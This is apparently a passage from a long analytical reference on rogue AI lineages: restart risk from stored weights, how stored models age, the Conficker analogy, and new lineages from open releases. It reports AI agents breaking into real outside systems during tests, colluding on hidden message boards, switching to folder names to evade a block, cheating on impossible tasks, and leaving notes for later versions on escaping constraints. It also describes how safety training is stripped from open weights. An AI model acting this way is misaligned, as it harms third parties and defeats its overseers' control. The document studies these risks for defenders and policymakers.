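If 100,000 holders each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of restarting a stored copy in a given year, the chance of a year without any restart is about 1 in 22,000. If each holder's chance were one in a million, there would still be a restart about once a decade. With 100 holders and a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, the average wait would be a century. Preventing a file from spreading therefore reduces the risk of a restart more than almost any later effort to change what its holders want.

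The SentinelLABS figures allow a rough check on the assumed chance. If one in 870 of 100,000 holders ran models with the safety rules switched off, that would be about 115 people. If one in a hundred of those people started a rogue agent and left it unsupervised, there would be about one restart during the 293 days of the scan. The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and people who leave their computers open to the internet may not be typical holders. The evidence is compatible with ten restarts a year or with one a decade.

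### When holders act together

Holders would probably not act independently, because the same news reaches all of them. Posts about GPT-4o surged when OpenAI first removed it, peaked around its retirement, and then declined, according to Wu. If holders influenced one another, the average could still be ten restarts a year, but the restarts would be clustered. For example, if an event that prompted 100 restarts at once happened once a decade on average, about 90% of years would have no restarts, and the chance of five such years in a row would be about 61%. Officials might scale back their response teams during a quiet period and then have few staff to deal with 100 restarts at once.

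The GPT-4o case also suggests that a surge of restarts is most likely soon after users lose access to a model. People protested and built substitutes when OpenAI took GPT-4o away, and an eradication campaign begins by taking a model away from all its users. This timing may help defenders, since they would still be fully mobilised when the first wave of restarts came.

Shared services can reduce the number of restarts, because one running system can serve people who would otherwise start their own. WormGPT's developers obtained GPT-J, trained it and found a server, so its 200 customers did not each have to. But if the authorities close a shared service, some of its customers may start their own copies.

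### Cost, penalties and loss of interest

Hardware limits what most people can run at home. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that about 87% of the models running on computers open to the internet were smaller than 10 gigabytes, about 1% were larger than 50, and 0.07% were larger than 500. If 0.07% of 100,000 holders could run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 70 people could restart it at home. If each had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year, a restart would happen about once in 140 years.

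That estimate is too low, because people who store very large models are more likely to own powerful machines, and others can rent them. At the earlier price of $1.50 an hour per processor, running Kimi K3.1 Pro on 18 processors for a day would cost about $650. A provocateur might be willing to pay that once. The cost deters people from keeping a large model running much more than from starting it, unless cloud providers check what their customers run.

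Nobody has tested how well penalties would deter people from restarting a model. The WormGPT developer told a journalist, "You can ask me anything," so he does not seem to have feared prosecution. A clear law might have stopped him, but it would have less effect if a determined few were responsible for most restarts. Suppose 100,000 people each hold a copy, ten of them account for all ten restarts a year, and the rest would never run the agent. A law that persuaded 90,000 of the rest to delete their files would remove 90% of the copies and prevent no restarts, whereas arresting five of the ten would halve the rate. The police would have to identify them first. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the computers it found, let alone name their owners.

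Loss of interest may prevent more restarts than the law does. The main GPT-4o petition passed 20,000 signatures after OpenAI announced the model's retirement in January 2026, but it had gained fewer than 4,000 more by October. If each holder's chance of restarting a copy halved every year and the number of holders stayed the same, the initial rate of ten restarts a year would lead to about 14 in total. After a little more than eight years, the expected number of further restarts would be below 0.05.

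However, a few people may never lose interest. Some GPT-4o supporters were still posting every day in October, eight months after the retirement. If 1% of the initial restart rate never faded, someone would restart a copy once a decade for as long as copies survived. People with no attachment to the original can also become interested, as when WormGPT's developers chose a two-year-old model that suited their purpose.

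## Whether stored copies become harmless with age

A two-year-old model was still good enough for WormGPT's developers, but whether a stored copy would still be dangerous after five or ten years is less clear. In the earlier model of rogue AI, R for a restarted copy fell below 1 after four years, but the four-year figure was an assumption.

A stored model ages mostly by falling behind as rival models, defences and hardware improve. Its absolute capability does not decline, because its weights do not change. A model that can guess a router's factory password today will still be able to guess it in 2036, though the guess will work only if the router still accepts that password.

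### How fast the frontier moves away

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. If that pace continues, a copy of a leading model stored today will trail the best new model after two years by:

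14 points a year × 2 years = 28 points

The same gap separates the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (121.9) from GPT-5 (150.0), which came out in August 2025. Progress could also slow. Earlier models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the copy would trail by 12 points.

Open-weight models, which are the most likely to be on strangers' disks, start slightly behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Their method favors open models, because it treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. On a stricter test, the lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points, so an open model stored today would be about 36 points behind after two years, roughly the gap between the June 2023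 GPT-4 and Kimi K3.

The true gap may be larger. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best closed models.

Open models are about as close to the frontier in hacking as in general ability, and hacking ability matters more for R. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models in 2026. Its July report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that they trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February. On simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps, it matched one from the previous November. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April.

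Closed models have been improving quickly at hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length here means the time a human expert would need. Over two years, that rate would multiply the length by about 34:

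2^(24 / 4.7) ≈ 34

Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would multiply the length by only 8. Forecasts of how outdated a stored copy will be therefore depend heavily on the latest few models.

None of these figures can be converted into R. They suggest that a two-year-old copy would do badly against a defender using a new model, but many of the machines it could attack would have no such defender.

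### Old weights and new vulnerabilities

Stored copies may age quickly, partly because a model's weights stop changing when training ends. Software companies fix the security flaws it learned about in training, and researchers find new ones that weren't in its training data. A model that relied only on what it had learned in training would slowly run out of ways to break into computer systems.

The AI worm built by Guan and colleagues got around this limit. It broke into machines through three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. While running, it read public advisories describing these flaws and worked out attacks from them.

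Guan and colleagues distinguish the facts available to a model from its ability to reason with them. Small models had done poorly in earlier hacking tests, and the researchers suspect that the models mainly lacked facts. For example, a small model might correctly conclude that a website is open to an attack on its database but fail to produce the exact text to send. The worm's scaffolding supplied such details when the model needed them.

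If they are right, the part of a model that goes out of date fastest is also the easiest to replace. Someone who restarted a 2026 model in 2030 could give it security advisories from 2030 and scaffolding that people had spent four years improving. The model might then be better at hacking than when it was new.

The evidence for this is limited. It covers only three vulnerabilities, and the test network had no defensive software. The advisories were also only months newer than the model's training data, so they described familiar kinds of software. By 2030, new advisories might describe technology absent from that data, and defenders with newer models might install patches much sooner.

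The security company TrendAI studied 97 vulnerabilities that botnets had used and found that attackers had a working method of exploiting them an average of 72 hours after they entered the US national database. One botnet, RondoDox, used 90 of the 97, so the average mostly describes a single group. An old model that needed a month to develop an attack would often be too late against a company that patches within a week, but a router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates would still be vulnerable.

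### Conficker after more than ten years

The Conficker worm shows how long a program can persist without improving. It began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. About 30% of Windows PCs still lacked the patch in January 2009. The last known version of the worm appeared in April 2009.

Computers infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions at a long list of web addresses that changed every day. Defenders took over those addresses, so the computers contacted them instead of the attackers. The attackers eventually abandoned the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover. The security company Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop (2017).

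| Date | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 9 to 15 million | Infected computers |
| Mid-2010 to mid-2011 | 1.7 million | Infected computers that Microsoft's security products detected |
| Six years after the takeover | Nearly 1 million | Infected machines reporting to the defenders' addresses |
| Mid-2015 | 400,000 | Infected computers |
| 2017 | 2.6 million | Infections that Trend Micro counted during the year |
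| 2019 | 500,000 | Infected computers |

The counts use different methods, so small differences between them mean little. If the counts are accurate, the number of infected computers halved every 15 to 17 months until mid-2015 and then stopped falling. The latest available estimate is from 2019, so the number may have dropped since.

A steady number of infections could mean that each infected computer infected about one more before somebody cleaned or replaced it (an R of about 1), or that the same computers stayed infected for years because nobody looked at them. Either way, the worm still had hundreds of thousands of hosts more than ten years after it appeared, even though nobody was improving it.

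Trend Micro's researchers blamed Conficker infections on old Windows systems that no longer received patches. In Microsoft's data from several years earlier, however, 92% of infections came through weak or stolen passwords and only 8% through unpatched systems, according to Dark Reading. The two explanations may apply to different machines, since most of the infections in Microsoft's data were in businesses, which were probably better at patching. The password explanation is more worrying for AI, because people keep choosing bad passwords, whereas a patch can remove a flaw for good.

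Conficker almost disappeared from some networks while it persisted elsewhere. In February 2014, Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, switched off its own monitoring for the worm (Jisc, 2014). Few vulnerable systems remained, and the monitoring was producing only a handful of alerts a day. On Dowdle's ladder, Jisc's network had reached control and was close to elimination, but the worm was nowhere near eradication worldwide.

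By then Conficker did little except copy itself, so its survival caused little damage. The same may not be true of rogue AI, because Conficker needed instructions from its operators to do anything else, whereas a restarted rogue agent could choose its own targets.

### Cheaper hardware brings more restarts

Falling hardware prices make stored models cheaper to run, which makes the defenders' task harder. At the earlier rental price, running a model as large as Kimi K3 for a year would cost about $237,000. Assuming the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same model would cost about $15,000 a year after ten years, slightly more than a small model costs to run today.

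More people would then be able to run the model at home. In the earlier estimate, based on a scan of computers with exposed AI software, only 70 of 100,000 holders could restart one of the largest models at home, and the average wait for a restart was about 140 years. If better home computers let 1,000 of them do so, the average wait would fall to about ten years.

Some open models are already cheap to use for long attacks. Using advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. DeepSeek's model was a weaker attacker, but $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with it.

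The price of computing power may not keep falling. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. A long shortage would keep old models expensive to run, although it would have little effect on people who already owned suitable hardware.

People with cheap hardware may also prefer a newer model. DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, scored 139.7 on Epoch's index in January 2025. Fifteen months later, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4 with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Anyone who only wanted that level of ability would have had no reason to run the older model. As hardware gets cheaper, the additional restarts therefore come mainly from people who want one particular model, such as its admirers or researchers who study it.

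### When the software around a file stops working

An undamaged model file can still fail to load because the software it depends on changes. Loading it requires inference software that can read its format, and that software needs drivers, the programs that let a computer use its graphics processor. In August 2023 the developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, replaced its file format, and newer versions could not open the old files.

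The repair was easy because the developers also provided a program that converted old files to the new format. Conversion only rearranges the same numbers, and once one person has written a converter, everyone can use it. Popular models may not need a converter. GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, still runs in current inference software.

Another option is an emulator, a program that imitates an older computer so that old software runs on a new machine without changes. Imitating a specialised graphics processor is difficult and slow, but few people would have to do it, because a programmer who knows the model's design can write new software for it. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which any processor can do. The new software need not reproduce every rounding error, since models keep working even with much less precise weights. Newer AI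 models could probably write most of the code.

Software decay is therefore a weak defence against a determined person. It may work better against unsupervised restarts. For example, a system update could disable the program that waits to restart the model in Gruetzemacher's scenario, and nobody would be there to fix it. If an administrator accidentally restored a rogue agent from a ten-year-old backup, it might not start on new hardware.

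The agent's memory file would probably lose its value before the weights did, because passwords change and hosting companies shut down servers when bills go unpaid. A restarted agent might know what its predecessor had planned but be unable to log in to its accounts or servers.

### Which dangers fade and which remain

How much protection age gives depends on what the model would be used against. The verdicts in this table are this reference's own.

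| Target | What changes over time | Protection from ageing |
|---|---|---|
| A well-run company network | Staff install patches and use newer defensive models | Strong |
| A market for paid AI work | Newer models do the same work better or more cheaply | Strong |
| A neglected device | Little, until the owner replaces it | Weak |
| A person open to deception | Banks and email providers add checks, but people's judgement changes slowly | Weak to moderate |
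| A biological protocol | The biology stays the same, though vaccines and checks on suppliers may improve | Weak |

Replacing neglected devices helps less than it may seem to. Many of the neglected TV boxes still running in 2034 will be ones that people are buying now, with software very familiar to a 2026 model. As long as owners neglect devices for years, an old model will keep finding machines that date from about the time it was released.

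A stored model's ability to deceive people also becomes outdated slowly. A rogue agent that can persuade a lonely person to send it money does not have to be more persuasive than the newest model. Some tricks stop working, such as imitating a customer's voice once a bank no longer accepts voice as proof of identity. But an agent that can hold a conversation can look for another trick, and it needs to fool only a few people.

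Age gives the least protection when a model's danger lies in correct information. The poliovirus sequence that researchers used in 2002 would produce the same virus today, and accurate laboratory instructions from an old model would stay accurate. Defenders can reduce this danger by developing better vaccines and checking who orders dangerous materials, but these measures take deliberate effort, not just time. Most uses of such instructions would be misuse by people, but a rogue agent could also give them to someone willing to follow them.

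Whether the total danger from stored copies rises or falls depends on how ageing compares with cheaper hardware. Let a be the number of years in which the average harm from a restart halves, and h the number of years in which the number of restarts doubles. If both rates stay constant, then:

harm in year t = harm in the first year × 2^(t/h − t/a)

Total harm falls only if the harm from each restart shrinks faster than the number of restarts grows. If restarts double every two and a half years and the harm from each halves every year, the total after five years is an eighth of its starting level. If the harm from each restart takes five years to halve, the total doubles in that time. Restarts stop increasing once everyone who wants to run the model can afford to, and deleting copies would slow the growth further.

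Nobody has measured a or h for any model. To estimate a, researchers could keep a few open-weight models unchanged and test them every year with the best scaffolding then available. They would need at least two isolated test networks, one up to date and actively defended, and one made of the kinds of neglected devices still connected to the internet. They would count how many working copies a restarted model made on each network before somebody removed it. If the number fell quickly from year to year on the first network but hardly changed on the second, officials would know that the age of stored copies was protecting companies but not eliminating the rogue AI population.

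AISI's current tests cannot provide this estimate because the simulated networks have no active defenders, and because AISI compares each open model with closed models instead of with that open model's earlier results. To estimate h, researchers could repeat the scan for exposed AI software each year and record how many of the computers found could run each old model. They would also need rental prices, since many people who restart a large model would rent the hardware.

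## New models as a fresh source of rogue AI

Newer models help make old copies obsolete, but any of them could also go rogue. Defenders might find every system and file of one rogue lineage and then face another from a model released a month later. Similarly, the smallpox campaign did nothing to stop new viruses from reaching people. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977, and doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981.

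### Ending a lineage and preventing the next one

Success against one lineage helps against the next to the extent that the same defenses work on both. Seizing disks, matching fingerprints and arresting people who restart a model target particular files or people, so they would do little against a new model. Patching routers and watching for intruders would lower R for any rogue system. That would limit the damage from new lineages without making them less frequent.

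If new lineages arise independently at an average rate of λ per year, then:

chance of no new lineage in T years = e^(−λT)

For a 95% chance that no new rogue lineage starts in a decade, λ would have to be about 0.005 per year, or one new lineage every 195 years on average. If developers released 100 capable models a year and each was equally likely to start a lineage, the chance per release would have to be about 1 in 19,500.

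Officials could not confirm from experience that the rate was this low. Five years with 500 releases and no rogue lineage would rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance above about 1 in 170 per release. Ruling out a chance above 1 in 19,500 would take nearly six centuries at that pace. Officials would need some other reason to trust new models, such as an understanding of what makes them go rogue.

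### How often new weights appear

One hundred open-weight releases is a realistic figure for 2026, at least if it includes small models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten main releases in the three weeks from 27 January to 17 February. In the autumn, Raschka covered another ten from October alone, and *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) adds six from a single week.

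The table lists some of the main releases. Most of the dates come from Raschka and from programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). The spring entries come partly from *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

| Developer | Some open-weight releases in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (27 January), K2.6 (spring), K3 (27 July), K3.1 Pro (early November) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (12 February), GLM-5.1 (spring), GLM-5.2 (16 June), GLM-5.3 (by late September) |
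| DeepSeek | V4-Pro and V4-Flash previews (April), updated V4-Flash (31 July), updated V4-Pro (August) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 (15 February), Qwen3.6-27B (spring), Qwen 3.8 27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August) |
| Xiaomi | MiMo 2.5 (spring) |

Moonshot AI published a new flagship model about every three months. Most of the year's releases were probably too weak to sustain themselves against any serious defence. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that even Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in only one of ten attempts, even though the network had no active defenders.

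But the share of releases that are strong enough is likely to grow, and small models are catching up quickly. Willison notes that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, one point behind GLM-5.2, which is 28 times as large and came out only two months earlier. This general index does not measure skill at self-replication, but the score makes Zhou and Freeman's projection that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 look reasonable.

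### Modified versions and missing safeguards

Each release also gives other people a model to modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were derived from others. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 documented derivatives. At that rate, 100 releases over a decade would lead to 14,600 modified versions. If all were equally likely to start a rogue lineage, each version's chance of doing so would have to be about 1 in 2.8 million to keep the total risk for the decade near 0.5%.

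That calculation exaggerates the problem, because many derivatives are only compressed copies and most base models attract far less interest than a popular one. But the documented trees leave out versions that people keep private or upload without naming the original.

People modify the modified versions too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) traced which Hugging Face models were derived from which, up to February 2026, and had to account for merges, which combine the weights of several models. If a merged model went rogue, officials might disagree about whether it belonged to one of its parents' lineages or started a new one.

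People can quickly remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research reported removing the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 30 minutes, using one GPU. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, says in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if the model resists hostile prompts well.

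Some new models have few safeguards to remove. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking without objecting. A model without safeguards makes it easier for someone to start a harmful agent and lose control of it, even though the model itself is not rogue.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from four American companies broke into outside computers without permission during tests of their hacking ability. Most of these incidents occurred in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli start-up that evaluates models for AI companies.

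| Developer | Model | What it did | How it reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Broke into Hugging Face in July | Exploited flaws in a server at OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Models in an Irregular test | Acted against a real site with the fictional target's name | Misconfigured test |
| Anthropic | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January | Misconfigured test |
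| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company's user data and deleted records | Misconfigured test |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed | Misconfigured test |
| Anthropic | Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped | Misconfigured test |
| Google | Gemini | Entered three companies' systems in May, then stopped | Misconfigured test |
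| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a weakness at an unnamed company | Misconfigured test |

The evidence for these cases varies in quality. Anthropic (2026) has published a long analysis of its incidents, but according to ComplexDiscovery, Meta has released no full report. Google's account comes mainly from press statements, which Sabin (2026) summarises in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

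OpenAI's case was the largest. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat.

The events before the attack show how a fix can block one route without removing agents' tendency to look for others. According to OpenAI, agents had already compromised an internal server that supplied them with software and had used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, blocked the routes they had used and resumed its tests two days later. On 8 July agents found a new way to communicate, by writing messages in folder names. Their model had been trained while the earlier message board existed.

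### One faulty test or a shared tendency

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real web domain. The real site was poorly protected, and Irregular argues that the break-ins are not evidence of anything notable about any particular model. It adds that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

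This account seems too narrow. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one depended on a matching company name. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

Because of the shared test partner, the eight entries in the table are not eight independent warnings. Seven of them depended on internet access that should not have been there, and they show little about how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. But the shared partner also meant that models from four companies had similar opportunities to attack real systems, and models from all four did. This strengthens the evidence, because if only one company's model had done so, its training would have been the obvious explanation.

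The models went wrong in different ways. Gemini stopped when it recognised that it had entered real companies' systems, and The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google does not consider the incidents a case of misalignment. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise included it. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

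Anthropic at first treated its incidents as operational failures, but after closer analysis it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. It could not find a single cause in their training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Without an explanation for the behaviour, a developer cannot be sure that its next model will continue this improvement.

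An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that misconfiguration is not the only cause of rogue behaviour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test in July. The institute had given them open internet access on purpose and had switched off some safety filters.

None of these incidents is known to have produced a self-sustaining population. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single running copy that worked for 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale, but their activity declined after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Neither company has reported that a model copied itself to an outside machine, although it is unclear from OpenAI's reports whether any weights left its systems.

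METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had assessed this risk earlier in the year, using internal models from the same four companies. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected these deployments to become much more robust within months. It also acknowledged that the companies could have left the exercise silently, so this was not a fully independent audit.

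UK AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If the same lag applied here, open models would have reached the level METR described between about June and October 2026. The date could be somewhat later because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones.

### A rough estimate of the inflow

The incidents allow a first attempt at estimating how often new lineages might arise:

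new lineages per year = agent runs per year × chance that a run attacks outsiders × chance that such a run starts a lineage

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had attacked outsiders, or about 1 in 23,500. If developers carried out a million such runs a year and one attack in 100 started a lineage, there would be 0.43 new lineages a year, or one every 2.3 years. The million runs and the 1-in-100 chance are invented figures, and they are the only reason this result is close to the rate in the earlier stock-and-flow model.

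The measured rate is also uncertain. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only one more run with an attack of similar severity, which makes the rate about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. The lower rate includes many transcripts in which the model had no internet access or no reason to attack anyone, while the higher rate comes from agents instructed to hack.

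Nobody knows how often an attack would lead to a lineage. None of the six runs copied its model elsewhere, but six runs are too few to rule out a chance of copying as high as about 40% per run, even if the runs were independent.

Some incidents probably go unnoticed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that two of the organisations Claude had entered did not know until Anthropic contacted them. Reporting rules may not help much. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes a specialist who thought even the attack on Hugging Face would not have been reportable under three American state laws.

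The same article cites a Reuters report that an unreleased OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. A new model that went rogue after reading such notes would share some of the old model's knowledge but perhaps none of its weights. Defenders who had erased the old weights would, strictly speaking, have ended that lineage, but the remaining notes would have helped start a new one.

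### Testing and staged release

Developers can test whether a model can replicate itself before they release it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included such a test in an assessment of 13 models, seven of them open. A model had to install a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. The new version added a scenario in which the model faced repeated threats of termination.

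This assessment shows how hard it is to keep up with new models. It covered models available by 31 January 2026 and is dated 15 February, by which time three of its seven open models had successors (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5). Testing each model before release would avoid that delay, but it would not cover versions that other people modified later.

Tests can also miss important behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show how severe Mythos 5's actions would be, because none had combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test.

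In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own servers and publishes the weights later. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai is withholding the weights of the model's successor, GLM-5.4, until it completes what it calls safety hardening.

The developer can withdraw the model during such a delay, but not afterwards. Defenders can also use the delay to find and patch flaws with the model's help, though two weeks is short, given how slowly people installed the patch against Conficker.

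The model Z.ai released after its delay was still a capable attacker. Willison quotes results from Anthropic for a test of 100 tasks, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2.

### Safeguards built into the weights

Filtering removes dangerous material before a model learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with texts about dangerous biology removed. The models knew little about the subject but performed normally on others. They also withstood further training on as much as 300 million tokens of related text, far more than earlier safeguards had.

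This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of weights, but it applies only to specific knowledge. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in a prompt, and someone with enough data could eventually teach them the missing information. A rogue agent would rely mainly on programming and managing servers, which are among the skills users want most, so filtering them out would ruin the product. Filtering might not work anyway, because GLM-5.3's hacking skills emerged in a later stage of training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

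Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards hard to remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then found that small changes to the test conditions could defeat it. Such a method might still stop people with little skill or patience, but it would take only one person who succeeded to put an altered copy into circulation.

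These safeguards mainly target what people ask a model to do. None removes the recklessness that Anthropic found in its own models. Removing it would require developers to find its source in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for such root causes after serious incidents.

### The case for releasing weights

Open models also help those who would have to fight a rogue AI. Hugging Face used one to respond to the July 2026 attack. Defenders can run an open model on private data without sending the data to another company, and no provider can cut off their access during an emergency. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that defenders could not use Anthropic's most advanced model while attackers could download a nearly equal one. He also expects criminals to sell access to open models, so his argument supports giving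 defenders better tools more than unrestricted release.

Concentrated control also has risks. If a few companies held all the capable models, their staff would decide who could use them, and a malicious insider could use a model against others or give its weights to a foreign government. Outside researchers would have more trouble finding flaws the companies had missed.

The incidents of 2026 also involved closed models, some of which had never been available to the public. Kimi K3, an open model, reached the internet in another misconfigured test and copied the answers from a public site, but it did not hack anyone. Callahan reports that the testing company, Frontier Security, blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while the UK institute blamed the company's configuration. According to The Next Web (2026), Frontier also argued that the case was more worrying than the American ones because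 anyone can already download the model.

Restricting releases could therefore lower the number of new lineages and weaken the defence against each of them. When R is below 1:

rogue systems per year = new lineages per year / (1 − R)

If open release led to ten new lineages a year and well-equipped defenders held R at 0.5, there would be 20 rogue systems a year. If restrictions halved the number of lineages but left defenders with poorer tools, so that R rose to 0.8, there would be 25. If R stayed at 0.5, the same restrictions would reduce the total to ten. Nobody has measured how much open models change R, so it is unclear which policy would control rogue AI better. Eradication would require almost no new lineages under either policy, and restricting open weights would not achieve that while companies' internal models could still go rogue.
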